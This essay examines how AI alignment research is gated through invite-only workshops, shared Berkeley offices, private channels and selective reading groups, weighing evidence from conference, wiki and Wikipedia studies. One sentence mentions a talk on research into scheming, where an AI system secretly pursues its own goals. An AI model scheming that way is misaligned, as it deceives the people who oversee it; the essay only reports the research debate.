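LessWrong's team publishes the newcomers' posts that its moderators reject, but organisers of workshops, shared offices, private channels and reading groups seldom publish anything about the people they turn away. Those people may never learn what the participants discussed. How much they lose depends on how the organisers choose participants, and even more on what anyone publishes afterwards.

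### Workshops

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, has held its Alignment Workshop in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore, San Diego, London and Seoul. FAR.AI counted 129 participants at the *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* and over 150 at the *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*. More than 200 people attended the London workshop in March 2026, and nearly 200 attended the one in Seoul that July.

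People attend by invitation, but anyone can ask to be considered. On its *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, FAR.AI asks applicants for their position, experience, research interests and what they hope to learn, and says a link to their Google Scholar page is "highly preferred". It also warns them three times not to expect a reply. Hase mistook a similar arrangement for an application to the Alignment Forum, but FAR.AI explains its arrangement in advance. Applicants still have no recourse. The preference for a Scholar page also makes published academics easier to recognise than people who have written good work on a blog.

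FAR.AI has not said what share of these people it invites. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a account by a Cambridge ERA:AI Safety Fellow who attended the London event, reports that FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the fellows who applied, or about four people. That implies about 27 applicants, so two more invitations would have raised the rate to 22%. The fellows had already passed one selection, so people without a fellowship may have had a lower rate.

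FAR.AI's published rules for the *London Alignment Workshop*, repeated for the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, make everything participants say at the venue or write on the event's platforms off the record by default. Participants can explicitly agree to let someone report a conversation, and speakers in the main room can put their own talks on the record. Journalists may attend and move around freely if they wear a press badge, but they can't record or take photographs unless the session is on the record or everyone has agreed. FAR.AI can remove people who break the rules.

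Most of the formal programme nevertheless becomes public. Two weeks after the London event, FAR.AI summarised 34 talks in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) and pointed readers to full recordings on YouTube. Three weeks after the Seoul event, it published *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), which describes the talks at much greater length and includes arguments from two panel discussions.

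Some of these public talks were critical of the field. In London, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argued that research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, may mislead because its methods are circular. Rohin Shah said that many theoretical proposals had little to do with how developers train and deploy models. These talks show that established researchers can criticise their colleagues on camera, but they are weaker evidence about junior researchers, who have more to lose by offending a future employer.

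Outsiders mainly miss out on the conversation. The newcomer in London had three or four arranged meetings a day and many unplanned ones. They asked several researchers why people who study the insides of models usually look at activations (the values a model computes for a particular input) instead of weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training). Some responded by asking what exactly the newcomer wanted to find out, which proved more useful than a direct answer. Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who criticised the project as if he were reviewing a paper. Over coffee, someone else suggested a collaboration.

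The newcomer thought selection helped, because everyone had passed a bar and strangers started with some trust in each other. That is plausible, but it was the newcomer's first event in the field, so they had no open event to compare it with.

ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, takes open applications. *Announcing ILIADIII* (2026) describes plans for a five-day event in Berkeley for 150 to 200 people. Tickets were free, and people who could not afford the journey could ask for help with travel and accommodation, though the organisers warned they might not be able to help everyone. They had run the first two conferences, in 2024 and 2025, in much the same way. ILIAD is about as large as the Alignment Workshops, so size alone does not explain why FAR.AI relies on invitations.

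ILIAD's organisers still decide whom to admit, and their announcement did not include their criteria. But the conference has a narrower subject than FAR.AI's, which probably leaves them with less selecting to do, since people with no interest in the mathematics have little reason to apply. Participants also propose and lead their own sessions, so a newcomer who is admitted can present an idea without having to persuade a programme committee.

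"Invite-only" can mean several things. FAR.AI called its *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, planned with a local partner for September 2026, invite-only, but let anyone interested apply. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, announced a closed conference on a public chat site for users of Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs by computer. The UK's AISI used invitations to bring in experts in subjects such as complexity theory and software verification, including some who had never worked on AI safety. Open applications alone might have drawn mostly people who already followed the field.

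Organisers can also hold more open events around a closed one. After the Vienna workshop, about 250 researchers came to an open social event, nearly twice as many as had attended the workshop. Nearly 100 people attended an informal day with 18 short talks and five discussion sessions. An evening social costs much less than a larger workshop and gives people without an invitation a chance at the kind of conversation that helped the newcomer in London.

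### Who gains from meeting

Researchers in other sciences have measured what people gain from attending meetings. The closest parallel to an alignment workshop is a Gordon Research Conference, which brings 80 to 150 specialists to a remote site for a week. Applicants submit an abstract, and the researchers who organise the conference decide whom to accept.

Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied 1,254 attendees of 15 of these conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995. They matched each attendee with one or two researchers who had not attended but had similar research topics and careers. They then compared the papers both groups wrote with conference participants over the five years before and after.

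Attending the conferences increased collaborations with other participants by 9.4% among people who had never written a paper with one, and by 19.5% among people who had. The total number of collaborations rose by only 2.1%, which could easily be chance, so the conferences mainly affected whom people worked with. Older researchers were more likely to attend, but attendees within ten years of their first paper were 64% more likely than their seniors to start writing with other participants. People based further away formed slightly fewer collaborations with other participants.

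The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. People who want new collaborators are more likely to go to a conference, which exaggerates its effect. To correct for this, Chai and Freeman predicted who would attend from the length of each person's career, the distance to the venue and how typical their research was of the conference. Without this correction, they estimated that attending increased collaborations about tenfold among people with no earlier ties. But the correction works only if factors such as career length affect collaboration solely by changing who attends, which is hard to believe. The effect also disappeared when the two groups were combined.

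Chai and Freeman wanted to compare people who attended with people who were accepted but stayed away. They could not get the data because the organisation behind the conferences had privacy concerns. A similar comparison later became possible when a hurricane led the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans. The association cancelled less than 48 hours before the meeting was due to start, by which time the programme was already public.

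*Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) compared the people listed in that programme with participants in the association's three previous meetings, and used another large political science meeting to allow for changes from year to year. The data covered 17,467 academics. Ordinarily, about 15.6% of participants would write a paper with someone else from the same meeting during the two years the study counted. The cancellation reduced that share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%.

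The loss was in collaborations between people at different institutions, while those between colleagues at the same institution did not clearly change. Collaborations between people who were presenting on the same broad theme fell by about half. New partnerships also declined more than existing ones, though this result was weaker when the study included only people who were almost certain to have attended.

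The academics who missed the meeting published about as many papers as before, and probably found some co-authors elsewhere. But the papers they wrote with others on the programme appeared in journals ranked about five places lower, on average, than papers by people who had met.

This is better evidence than the Gordon study because the hurricane affected people regardless of how much they wanted to collaborate. But the cancelled meeting had more than 4,000 names in its programme, and losing a large conference may have different effects from being turned away from a small workshop. The studies also differ on who gains most. Chai and Freeman found a larger effect among people with existing ties, while Campos and colleagues found it mainly among new partners.

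Brief contact can lead to collaboration even when people don't choose whom they meet. Campos and colleagues cite an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which organisers randomly assigned researchers to rooms to discuss ideas for a grant. Researchers were 75% more likely to apply for the grant with someone from their own room than from another room.

*The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* found that scientists who had reviewed grants together at the US National Institutes of Health cited each other more often for up to ten years afterwards, and that the effect grew the more often they had met. If this also happens in alignment research, people who keep meeting at closed workshops will cite each other more than they cite equally good researchers outside. An organiser who then uses citations to decide whom to invite will mostly choose the same people again.

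All this suggests that an organiser can do more good by inviting someone junior or isolated than by inviting another well-connected senior researcher. But the others come partly to meet the senior people. The newcomer in London benefited from talking to people who had spent longer on the problem, so a workshop of only newcomers would have helped less.

### Offices

Admission to a shared office lasts for months or years, so it affects whom researchers talk to every day. Organisers also have to make a more personal judgement about who will be pleasant to sit next to.

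Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality. By Habryka's estimate, 500 to 600 people used them, including guests and partygoers, and 100 or more had more or less permanent access. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, or up to $1,100 for each person with permanent access. Lightcone closed the offices in March 2023 and published its reasons in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

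According to Ben Pace, who ran the offices with Habryka, the team invited people whose work on existential risk it respected, and people and organisations in good standing with the effective altruism movement, for instance because a major funder supported them. It kept out people who had broken important norms, for example by lying or committing sexual assault, and people whom many others would find scary or hard to be around. In the last year, Pace had mostly relied on people's standing in the movement. He had come to think that this let in many people who had not done great work and did not seem to care much about ethics.

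This approach was weak because it left the decision to other people. A funder may support an organisation for reasons unrelated to whether its staff would be good to share an office with. Lightcone no longer trusted the movement's judgement after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been one of the movement's main funders, and so had little reason to trust its own guest list.

Habryka, by contrast, thought it was "probably a terrible mistake" that he had given in to strong social pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward. He also worried that the offices had created a social hierarchy based on things he did not care about. He thought inner-circle dynamics had become a lot worse with more money and status around, and even he was anxious about being left out. A stricter standard would have reduced the false acceptances that Pace was unhappy about,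 but it would not have fixed Habryka's false rejections, because the team had judged people by the wrong thing.

Few organisers have said so plainly that their own gatekeeping created insiders. Habryka had no obvious reason to exaggerate his mistakes, but he wrote the list in October 2022, when he felt gloomy about the whole field. He also suspected that he felt alienated partly because his surroundings had become more professional. His main reason for closing was doubt that the movement was good for the world, rather than the gatekeeping. He thought the movement had helped to create the leading AI companies and speed up their work, so he no longer wanted to help it grow.

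Pace had also hoped the offices would produce more collaboration, but he thought few new projects had come out of them, except between people who already had a long history together. This fits Chai and Freeman's finding of a larger effect for people with earlier ties. Many trainees from MATS, the mentoring programme, had spent two and a half months in the offices, but Pace would have preferred to get to know people at a four-day workshop and then invest in a few of the best.

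Before announcing the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of three organisations based in the offices and 13 other users, for an average of 45 minutes each. He learned of several good effects, which he did not specify, and became more hopeful about building something similar. Holding such interviews every six months might have helped an organiser notice both the benefits and the problems sooner.

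FAR.AI, one of the three organisations, opened a shared office, FAR Labs, in Berkeley in the same month that Lightcone's closed. After about six months the office had some 30 members, mostly from four organisations, so employers had in effect chosen most of them. FAR.AI then invited applications from other organisations and from independent researchers. It wanted members' fees to cover the full cost.

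Lightcone has since opened Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue where ILIAD meets. In early 2025 a LessWrong user asked how it differed from the offices that the team had recently thought might be harmful. A team member answered that Lighthaven mostly hosts events and charges for most things, which made relationships with its users "a lot less weird and sycophantic". They added that it was more selective about whom it supported long term, but less insular because its events brought in people from neighbouring communities.

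| | Lightcone Offices, 2021–23 | FAR Labs, late 2023 | Lighthaven, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 100 or more | About 30, with a target of 40 to 50 | 10 to 20, plus visitors to events |
| Who paid | Lightcone | Mostly the members | Mostly the customers |
| Main way in | The team's judgement | A job at a member organisation, or an application | A place at an event |

Charging for desks also restricts access, since it excludes people without funding, such as many independent researchers. But the price is the same for everyone and known in advance, so nobody has to impress the host or guess what the host thinks of them. Free desks attract the people who need them most, but they also give everyone a reason to stay on good terms with whoever hands them out.

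Shared offices do not normally publish anything about what happens inside them. Outsiders miss the lunchtime conversations and introductions, and they can't tell how much these matter. Habryka had heard from many alignment researchers that they thought better after some distance from Berkeley, though he didn't know whether their work showed it. If they were right, outsiders may sometimes have missed less than they imagined.

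### Private channels and documents

On 26 January 2023, Pace announced the closure of the Lightcone offices on their Slack, and he and Habryka explained their thinking in a special channel. They later published these private messages on LessWrong.

The messages were unusually frank. Habryka wrote that he was only slightly better at judging the moral character of Anthropic's leaders than of FTX's. Pace thought the alignment field had little innovation and "pretty bad politics". Habryka had also said he was not confident about the details and was still working out what he thought, which is easier to admit in a private channel.

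Habryka said the messages were easy to share afterwards, and that he might write a longer retrospective one day. Pace lightly edited one of his own messages and added a few examples. They published only their own side of the discussion, apart from one user's question, so outsiders can read why Lightcone closed the offices but not how the people who worked there replied.

Habryka's list also shows how privacy can protect powerful people. He wrote that several influential people had recently messaged him to ask that he remove LessWrong posts and comments or threaten their authors with moderation. The subjects included whether OpenAI took alignment seriously and whether researchers should work on increasing human intelligence. None of these people had publicly replied to argue against what they wanted removed. This is only Habryka's account, but if he had agreed, the authors could not have answered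 the real objection and readers would not have known about it.

On EleutherAI's open Discord server, by contrast, outsiders could follow an argument as it happened and join in. Old discussions on an open server can still be hard to find, though, because search engines don't normally index Discord messages. The Lean community solved this by publishing a web archive of its chat, where anyone can still read Irving's timestamped message about the AISI conference.

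The OpenAI Forum, OpenAI's discussion community, is partly open. It covers the uses of AI in many fields, not just alignment. Guests can watch live events and recordings, but only members can join discussions, contact each other and attend gatherings at the company's offices. Members need an invitation from a current member or an employee and must show expertise, which OpenAI defines broadly to include community leadership and lived experience. OpenAI says limiting membership helps keep discussions "insightful, credible, and productive".

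Like FAR.AI, OpenAI publishes talks but limits conversations to people it has chosen. It also bans anonymous profiles and checks members' identities, usually through LinkedIn. This keeps out spam, but probably also some people who would speak frankly, such as employees who would criticise their own company only under a false name. LessWrong is open and allows pseudonyms, so such people may be safer speaking there.

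A document shared with a few colleagues, on Google Docs for example, is a smaller private space. The author picks the readers, who comment beside the sentences they object to. The author can drop a bad idea without embarrassment, and readers can be blunter than they would be in public. But people who read the finished piece don't see the objections the author has already answered, so they may raise them again. If the author abandons the idea, nobody outside the group learns that it failed.

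This can waste a lot of work. Suppose ten research groups each have a 20% chance of trying the same mistaken idea in a given year. On average, two of them will try it. If the first group to fail published a short note and the others read it in time, only the first attempt would take place, and the average would fall to about 0.9. Few people write such notes, since a failed idea brings little credit.

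Private channels also make what people know depend on whom they know. One biologist told Chai and Freeman about hearing of microRNAs, small molecules that help control genes, at a railway station on the way to a conference, long before anyone published on them. This greatly helped the people who happened to be there and put everyone else working on the same problem at a disadvantage without their knowing it.

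Outsiders can't reliably count invitation-only workspaces or the documents that circulate in them, so they can't tell how much alignment research takes place there. Members can partly make up for this by publishing some of what they discuss. An author can end a published piece with the best objections to the private draft, without naming who made them. Members of a channel can ask one person to write up any discussion that reaches a conclusion. To speak candidly, people mostly need to keep private who said something and when, and much less often the argument itself.

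### Reading groups

Reading groups can be selective even though the texts are usually public and anyone can start another group. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), which brings together students and professionals in Cambridge, England, selects its members. They meet regularly to read papers and discuss them with invited researchers, who have included Neel Nanda, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and Alan Chan of GovAI, a research group on AI policy. CAISH's *Membership Application* requires applicants to know a good deal about AI safety, for example from taking the group's introductory course.

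This requirement is reasonable because discussion of a new paper slows down when someone has to explain the basic terms, and a small group with a guest for one evening has little time. AISST has a similar rule at Harvard.

Non-members can still hear from the same researchers. Nanda and Hobbhahn spoke at FAR.AI's London workshop in 2026, Chan spoke in Seoul, and FAR.AI published summaries of all three talks. CAISH's members can also ask questions, often about a paper they have all just read. CAISH doesn't mention publishing notes from its meetings, though notes would be an easy way to share some of the answers.

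Besides the reading group, CAISH gives members priority for its office, research programmes and a winter workshop, and introduces them to former members at places such as Google DeepMind and the UK's AISI. Someone turned away can still read the papers online but misses the introductions. CAISH could admit people to the reading group based on what they know, and decide separately who gets a desk or a place on a research programme.

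The ERA fellowship, through which the newcomer in London entered the field, is a research programme and is much more selective. The newcomer unofficially put its acceptance rate at less than 1%. Even if the rate were several times higher, the selectors would have had to reject many people they could not clearly distinguish from those they accepted.

A rejection matters more when each programme treats participation in the previous one as evidence of ability. Suppose someone must get through an introductory course, a members' group and a research fellowship, and each wrongly rejects 30% of good candidates, independently of the others. Only about 34% of good candidates would get through all three. In practice the mistakes are probably not independent, because someone rejected early has less to put on the next application. CAISH lists its introductory course only as an example of how applicants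 can show knowledge, so people who missed the course or were rejected from it can still apply if they have learned the material another way.

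## Checking whether gates improved the discussion

Organisers restrict entry because they expect it to improve the discussion. To check whether it did, they need a measure of quality, an estimate of how the discussion would have gone without the gate, and a way to identify good work that the gate kept out. Alignment researchers have published very little evidence of this kind about their own forums and workshops. The stronger studies cover wikis and Reddit, where people write about video games, encyclopedia subjects and horror stories, so their findings may not fully apply to discussions among experts.

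### What would count as evidence

Votes are the easiest measure of quality, since forums already collect them. But the Alignment Forum's administrators chose most of the people whose votes count there. If they chose badly, members with the same poor taste would still give one another high scores. It would be fairer to have independent readers rate a mixed sample of posts without seeing the authors, scores or source sites.

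Those readers would need to know what to look for, and a survey by the Forum's team could help. During the 2018 trial, the team asked 34 early users how often they would like to see various kinds of post if one post appeared each day. A score of 5 meant a third of all posts, 4 meant one every week or two, and 1 meant one a year. New theoretical research on alignment averaged 4.4, research on machine learning 4.2, and good informal discussion of methods and assumptions 4.1. Summaries of earlier work averaged 3.7, and ordinary forecasting about advanced AI averaged 2.2.

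Anyone could sort a sample of the Forum's posts into the same categories and see whether members got the mixture they had asked for. That would test whether the gate kept the site relevant, as the administrators say they want, but not whether the posts were correct. The preferences of 34 people in 2018 also may not match those of today's readers.

Working out what would have happened without the gate is harder. The Forum's posts are probably better on average than the alignment posts that nobody promoted from LessWrong, but members promote the posts they like, so this would be true even if the Forum had no effect on what anyone wrote. An organiser needs to know whether researchers wrote more, or better, because they had a restricted place to do it. The best evidence that they did is still Habryka's report that almost all the researchers his team consulted said they would not take part in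 an open forum.

A rule change allows a better comparison, because mostly the same people use a site just before and just after it. The team opened the Forum's review queue in August 2021 and introduced automatic rate limits on LessWrong in June 2023, so someone could compare the good posts written in the weeks before and after each date. The period would have to be short, because the surge in posts about AI began only eight months after the queue opened. The team could learn more by applying a new rule to a random half of new users and comparing the two halves.

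The good work that a gate keeps out is the hardest to see. LessWrong's rejected posts are public, so outsiders can at least look for mistaken rejections. Overlooked posts are harder to find because nobody has marked them as overlooked, and if a researcher reads the rules and decides not to write anything, no post exists to examine.

This probably affects how moderators set their standards. Readers vote down bad posts and complain about them, but nobody on the site notices when moderators discourage a good author. Moderators who learn only from the mistakes they hear about will tend to keep tightening the rules, even after this starts to do more harm than good. The average quality of the remaining posts may well rise each time, which will seem to prove the moderators right.

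### Activity on the Alignment Forum

The 34 people in the 2018 survey predicted that together they would write 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day, and the team promised, with a winking face, to report on their accuracy in a year. As the Forum neared its third anniversary, the team reported about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments since 2018. If the count ran from the launch in late October 2018 to late August 2021, it covers about 1,035 days, or 1.9 posts and 8.7 comments a day.

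That is about twice as many posts as predicted and nearly three times as many comments. However, the respondents were predicting only their own contributions, while the totals include everyone's. The team estimated that the Forum had 50 to 100 members, so a fairer comparison assumes that all of them were as active as the respondents expected to be:

| | Posts a day | Comments a day |
|---|---|---|
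| Prediction of the 34 respondents | 0.99 | 3.2 |
| The same rate for 50 members | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| The same rate for 100 members | 2.9 | 9.4 |
| Totals near the third birthday | 1.9 | 8.7 |

By this comparison, the Forum was about as active as its early users had expected. The totals slightly overstate its activity, because they include promoted work by non-members and LessWrong comments that the software tagged when a member replied.

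The totals may also include work imported from MIRI's older forum. The team wrote that researchers had contributed the posts and comments since the launch, but it may have counted everything in the database. Even so, imported work is unlikely to explain why the totals are so far above the original prediction. To bring the rate down to 0.99 posts a day, about 975 of the 2,000 posts would have to come from the older forum. That is about 0.7 posts a day between its public opening in 2015 and the launch of its replacement, which seems a lot for a small site devoted to a few mathematical problems. About 5,700 of the comments would also have to be old, or more than four a day. Counting from the start of the trial in July 2018 also makes little difference, giving 1.7 posts and 7.9 comments a day.

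Even an exact count of posts and comments would measure only how much people wrote, and a long quarrel can produce as many comments as a series of useful corrections. A forum meant to protect researchers' time might be better with fewer posts, so a successful gate could reduce activity. Nobody ran an open version of the Forum at the same time, so we can't tell from the totals whether one would have attracted more people or driven the best ones away.

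There is better evidence that researchers valued the site. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues in which about half the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. The Forum had therefore attracted regular authors, which Habryka said earlier alignment forums had usually failed to do. But the result depends on whom the survey reached, and researchers who published mainly in journals may have been less likely to hear about it. The survey also can't separate the effect of restricting membership from that of sharing an audience with LessWrong.

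In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected alignment research from several media, including 2,138 Alignment Forum posts up to March 2022. They used software to group the texts by similarity, without choosing the groups' subjects in advance. They concluded that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were developing in parallel. They also thought that researchers' emphasis on exchanging information quickly had made the field opaque and hard for young people to enter. The Forum's team wanted both fast publication and an easier start for new researchers, and this finding suggests that the two aims can conflict.

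The analysis can't show whether the gate worked. A good post and a confused post on the same subject use many of the same words, so software that groups texts by similarity tends to put them together. Post counts show that the field grew, but more people and money were coming into it, so it would probably have grown without a members' forum. The data also predate the surge of April 2022, so they describe a much smaller field than today's.

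The study's figures also don't fit neatly with the team's. At 1.9 posts a day, the Forum should have added nearly 400 posts between August 2021 and March 2022, but the study's count of 2,138 is only about 140 more than the team's rounded total. Either the pace had slowed or the two counts covered different posts.

A newer review of the field covers the year to 30 November 2025. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers grouped work by research agenda, which they identified by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". This grouping helps readers find out who is working on what, but not compare restricted spaces with open ones, because one agenda can include posts, papers and work from several organisations.

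### Wikis that began to require accounts

*The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) provides the best measurement of what a gate keeps out. Hill and Shaw studied wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom), where volunteers write about subjects such as video games and television programmes. Most of these wikis let anyone edit without an account. In 2012 the company's staff gave Hill and Shaw a list of 181 wikis that had started to require accounts, at their administrators' request or with their consent.

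Hill and Shaw left out wikis that were too new or too quiet, and some where the change had not really stopped unregistered editing. They then compared the eight weeks before and after the change in the remaining 136 wikis. Their model accounted for each wiki's existing growth or decline, so they attributed only a sudden jump at the time of the change to the new rule.

They counted an edit as bad if someone later undid it completely. They measured good work in two ways, by counting the edits that nobody undid and by adding up how many words survived through later versions of the page. For a typical wiki, they estimated these weekly figures:

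| | Accounts optional | Accounts required | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that someone later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody undid | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Surviving words, counted once per version | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |
| Accounts making their first edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The rule deterred 242 edits a week, only 34 of them bad, so the wiki lost about six good edits for each bad one it avoided (Hill and Shaw say seven). The share of edits that were bad fell from about one in 15 to about one in 42. An administrator reading the recent edits would have seen that improvement but not the good edits that were never made.

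This is the opposite of the result in the invented example of LessWrong's newcomers, where strict review kept out 7.5 bad posts for each good one it lost. A reviewer looks at each contribution, while an account requirement puts the same small obstacle in front of everyone. The wikis also had few bad edits to begin with, so most of the people the obstacle put off were bound to be useful contributors.

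People who already had accounts also made about 37% fewer good edits, although the rule required nothing new of them. Hill and Shaw suggest that outsiders' contributions, even poor ones, prompt established editors to improve a page. Something similar may happen on the Alignment Forum, where members seem to promote outsiders' comments mainly to reply to them. If so, keeping outsiders away could also lead members to write less.

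The study has no comparison group of wikis that kept unregistered editing, because Hill and Shaw doubted that they could find truly comparable ones. Administrators may have asked for the change at an unusual time, such as during a wave of vandalism that would soon have passed anyway. Hill and Shaw found no sign of such a bias but could not rule it out. Results also varied between wikis, with good edits falling in 86 and rising in 50. The increase in new accounts was small and uncertain, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the largest 5% of wikis.

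Other evidence points the same way, though. Hill and Shaw cite a citizen science project whose volunteers classified over 60% more items when they didn't need accounts. They also cite an unpublished Wikimedia Foundation study in which asking people to register reduced overall productivity by 25–30%.

These findings apply most directly to small obstacles that organisers hardly think of as gates, such as the Alignment Forum comment box that lost visitors' text in 2021. If requiring an account prevents a third of good edits, losing a comment must have put off some people with something useful to add.

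Hill and Shaw's results are harder to apply to the Forum's membership rule. Anyone can undo a bad wiki edit in seconds, but a bad argument on a research forum can occupy several experts before one of them refutes it. By Hill and Shaw's figures, the account requirement would have been worthwhile only if a bad edit did about six times as much harm as a good edit did good. That seems unlikely for a wiki about a television programme, but more plausible for a forum whose readers have very little time. Hill and Shaw accept that a rule like this could be worthwhile if each bad contribution did a lot of damage.

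They also point out that communities that require accounts from the start may behave differently from those that add the requirement later. The Forum restricted membership from the beginning, so LessWrong's tightening in 2023 is the closer parallel. Eight weeks is also too short to test Yudkowsky's claim that poor contributors gradually drive out a site's best members. The study would have missed any of those members who came back months after the wikis became tidier.

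### Wikipedia's quality controls

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia grew from hundreds in 2001 to 56,400 in March 2007, then began to fall. As the site grew, editors wrote stricter policies and built software to find and undo bad edits quickly. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) asked whether these measures had driven away good newcomers, or whether editors were rejecting more newcomers because later arrivals were worse.

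To separate the two explanations, they took a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three experienced Wikipedia editors rated what each newcomer had done in their first session, without seeing when it took place. The raters chose among four categories, from vandals to people who made valuable contributions, and often disagreed. When the researchers merged the four categories into two, people who meant well and people who did not, 93.6% of the ratings agreed with the group's rating.

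The share of newcomers who meant well fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006. It stayed fairly steady after that, but the site began treating them differently. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. Newcomers whose work was undone or deleted were also less likely to stay, even after controlling for the year they joined and how much they had done.

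Rejection can explain only part of this decline. If every newcomer whose edits someone undid had left for good, and everyone else had behaved as before, the extra rejections would have reduced the share who stayed from 25.6% to about 22%, not to 11.7%. This calculation omits deleted articles and rejections after the first session, which probably mattered too. But Halfaker and colleagues also found that newcomers became less likely to stay over the years for reasons that their measures of rejection did not capture. The half-year figures are also imprecise, because each sample had only about 80 well-meaning newcomers. The fall from 25.6% to 11.7% means that roughly 9 of them stayed instead of 20.

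In the study's sample, editors used automated tools for none of the rejections of well-meaning newcomers in 2006, but for 40% of them by 2010. Wikipedia editors customarily discuss disagreements about an edit on a page attached to the article. When newcomers tried to do this in 2010, editors who had undone the edit by hand replied 56% of the time, while those using Huggle, a program designed for judging edits as fast as possible, replied on average 7% of the time. Newcomers were also even less likely to stay if they were rejected with a tool, though that estimate was only just distinguishable from chance.

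The Wikipedia study is relevant to LessWrong's automatic rejection of posts that look machine-written. It suggests that an automatic rejection may discourage a good newcomer more than a moderator's would, and that organisers should check whether anyone answers the people who object. But Halfaker and colleagues also thought that without Wikipedia's tools, volunteers would have had to do far more work and the encyclopedia would probably have got worse.

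Newcomers also found it harder to change the rules. Wikipedia's editors accepted 12% of proposed policies in 2005 (27 of 217), 7% in 2006 (24 of 348), and about 7.5% a year after that. Newer editors were more likely than older ones to have their changes to existing policies undone. Later arrivals therefore worked under rules that earlier editors had written for a different situation. Alignment forums have always left these decisions to a small team, so their newcomers had less influence to lose, but they are in a similar position.

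TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018), in *Revisiting “The Rise and Decline” in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, repeated some of these tests on hundreds of Wikia wikis and reproduced earlier findings, so the pattern is not unique to one very large website. This supports the idea that quality controls put people off, but there may be another explanation. An essay in The Signpost (2020), the newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, found a similar rise and long decline in active contributors to eight of the largest language editions, while the number of readers kept rising. Perhaps all eight adopted similar controls, or perhaps volunteer communities usually grow quickly and then shrink, whatever rules they adopt.

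The Wikipedia percentages can't predict how many alignment researchers a forum would lose. A Wikipedia newcomer may spend a few minutes on an edit and have no reason to return. A researcher may have spent weeks on a post that a moderator rejects, which could make the disappointment worse, but they also have a professional reason to keep trying. Hase applied to the Alignment Forum three times and kept publishing elsewhere.

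The method would transfer much better. Experienced researchers could rate newcomers' first posts on LessWrong from 2021 to 2026 without seeing the dates, scores or moderators' decisions. If the share of promising newcomers stayed the same while moderators rejected a larger share of newcomers, the moderators would have reason to think their standard was too high. The raters would probably disagree about research more than Wikipedia's raters disagreed about good intentions, so it would be wise to ask them a simple question, such as whether the author deserved a reply.

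### A Reddit community that absorbed a surge

Strict controls may put off good newcomers, but an uncontrolled influx could ruin a community. The standard example is the "Eternal September" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. New university students used to arrive every autumn and slowly learn the customs, until commercial access in 1993 brought in newcomers all year round.

*Surviving an "Eternal September"* (Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill, 2016) describes a community that coped much better. NoSleep, a section of Reddit where people share and discuss horror fiction, had a massive, sudden and sustained increase in members, but interviewees thought it had come through without a major incident. Kiene and colleagues attribute this to active and well-coordinated administrators, a sense of community that led ordinary members to help with moderation, and software that limited the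 damage when people broke the rules. In a summary on the Community Data Science Collective's blog, they add that interviewees mentioned the voting system and the button for reporting bad posts as easy ways to deal with disruptive people.

The study shows that a large influx does not always ruin a community, and its explanation is plausible. But interviews about one community can't show which of the three features mattered, or whether NoSleep would have coped without any of them. Other communities may have had all three and still declined. The researchers also relied on participants' memories and opinions, and did not measure whether the stories got better or worse. People who disliked the changes may have left before anyone could interview them, and Yudkowsky's argument is about those people.

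NoSleep also kept people from breaking its rules without limiting who could join, so its example supports moderation more than restricted membership. LessWrong's first-post review and rate limits are similar, but the site can't rely on voting as much as NoSleep can. A horror fan can judge a story by reading it, but only a few readers may be able to tell whether a technical alignment argument is right.

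## Checking who was kept out, and giving them a way in

Hill and Shaw had a record of each wiki from before its rules changed, so they could estimate how many good edits the wikis lost. Nobody has made a similar estimate for alignment research, so the evidence about people kept out of its restricted spaces comes mostly from individual accounts and the moderators' replies.

Newcomers and outside critics have different complaints. A newcomer usually shares the field's aims and wants to take part, so clearer rules or a quicker answer may be enough. Many critics don't want to join because they think the field is asking the wrong questions, and giving them an account would not address that objection.

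### What stops newcomers

Some newcomers never get an answer. Hase's applications to the Alignment Forum are the best-documented case. FAR.AI's applicants know not to expect a reply, but they still can't tell whether anyone considered them or whether they should try again.

Others can't find the rules or tell whether they apply to them. When LessWrong tightened its standards in 2023, a moderator admitted that it was hard to point newcomers to "the basics" they were expected to know, because nobody had indexed them well. One reader noted that the team had not defined a "new user". Another, who had joined long before but had only 4 karma, asked whether the new limits would apply to them.

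Vocabulary keeps people out of both LessWrong and academic venues. LessWrong expects newcomers to know its founding essays, while many people who learned to write there can't write for academics. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning venues. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they usually told him that they were too busy, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

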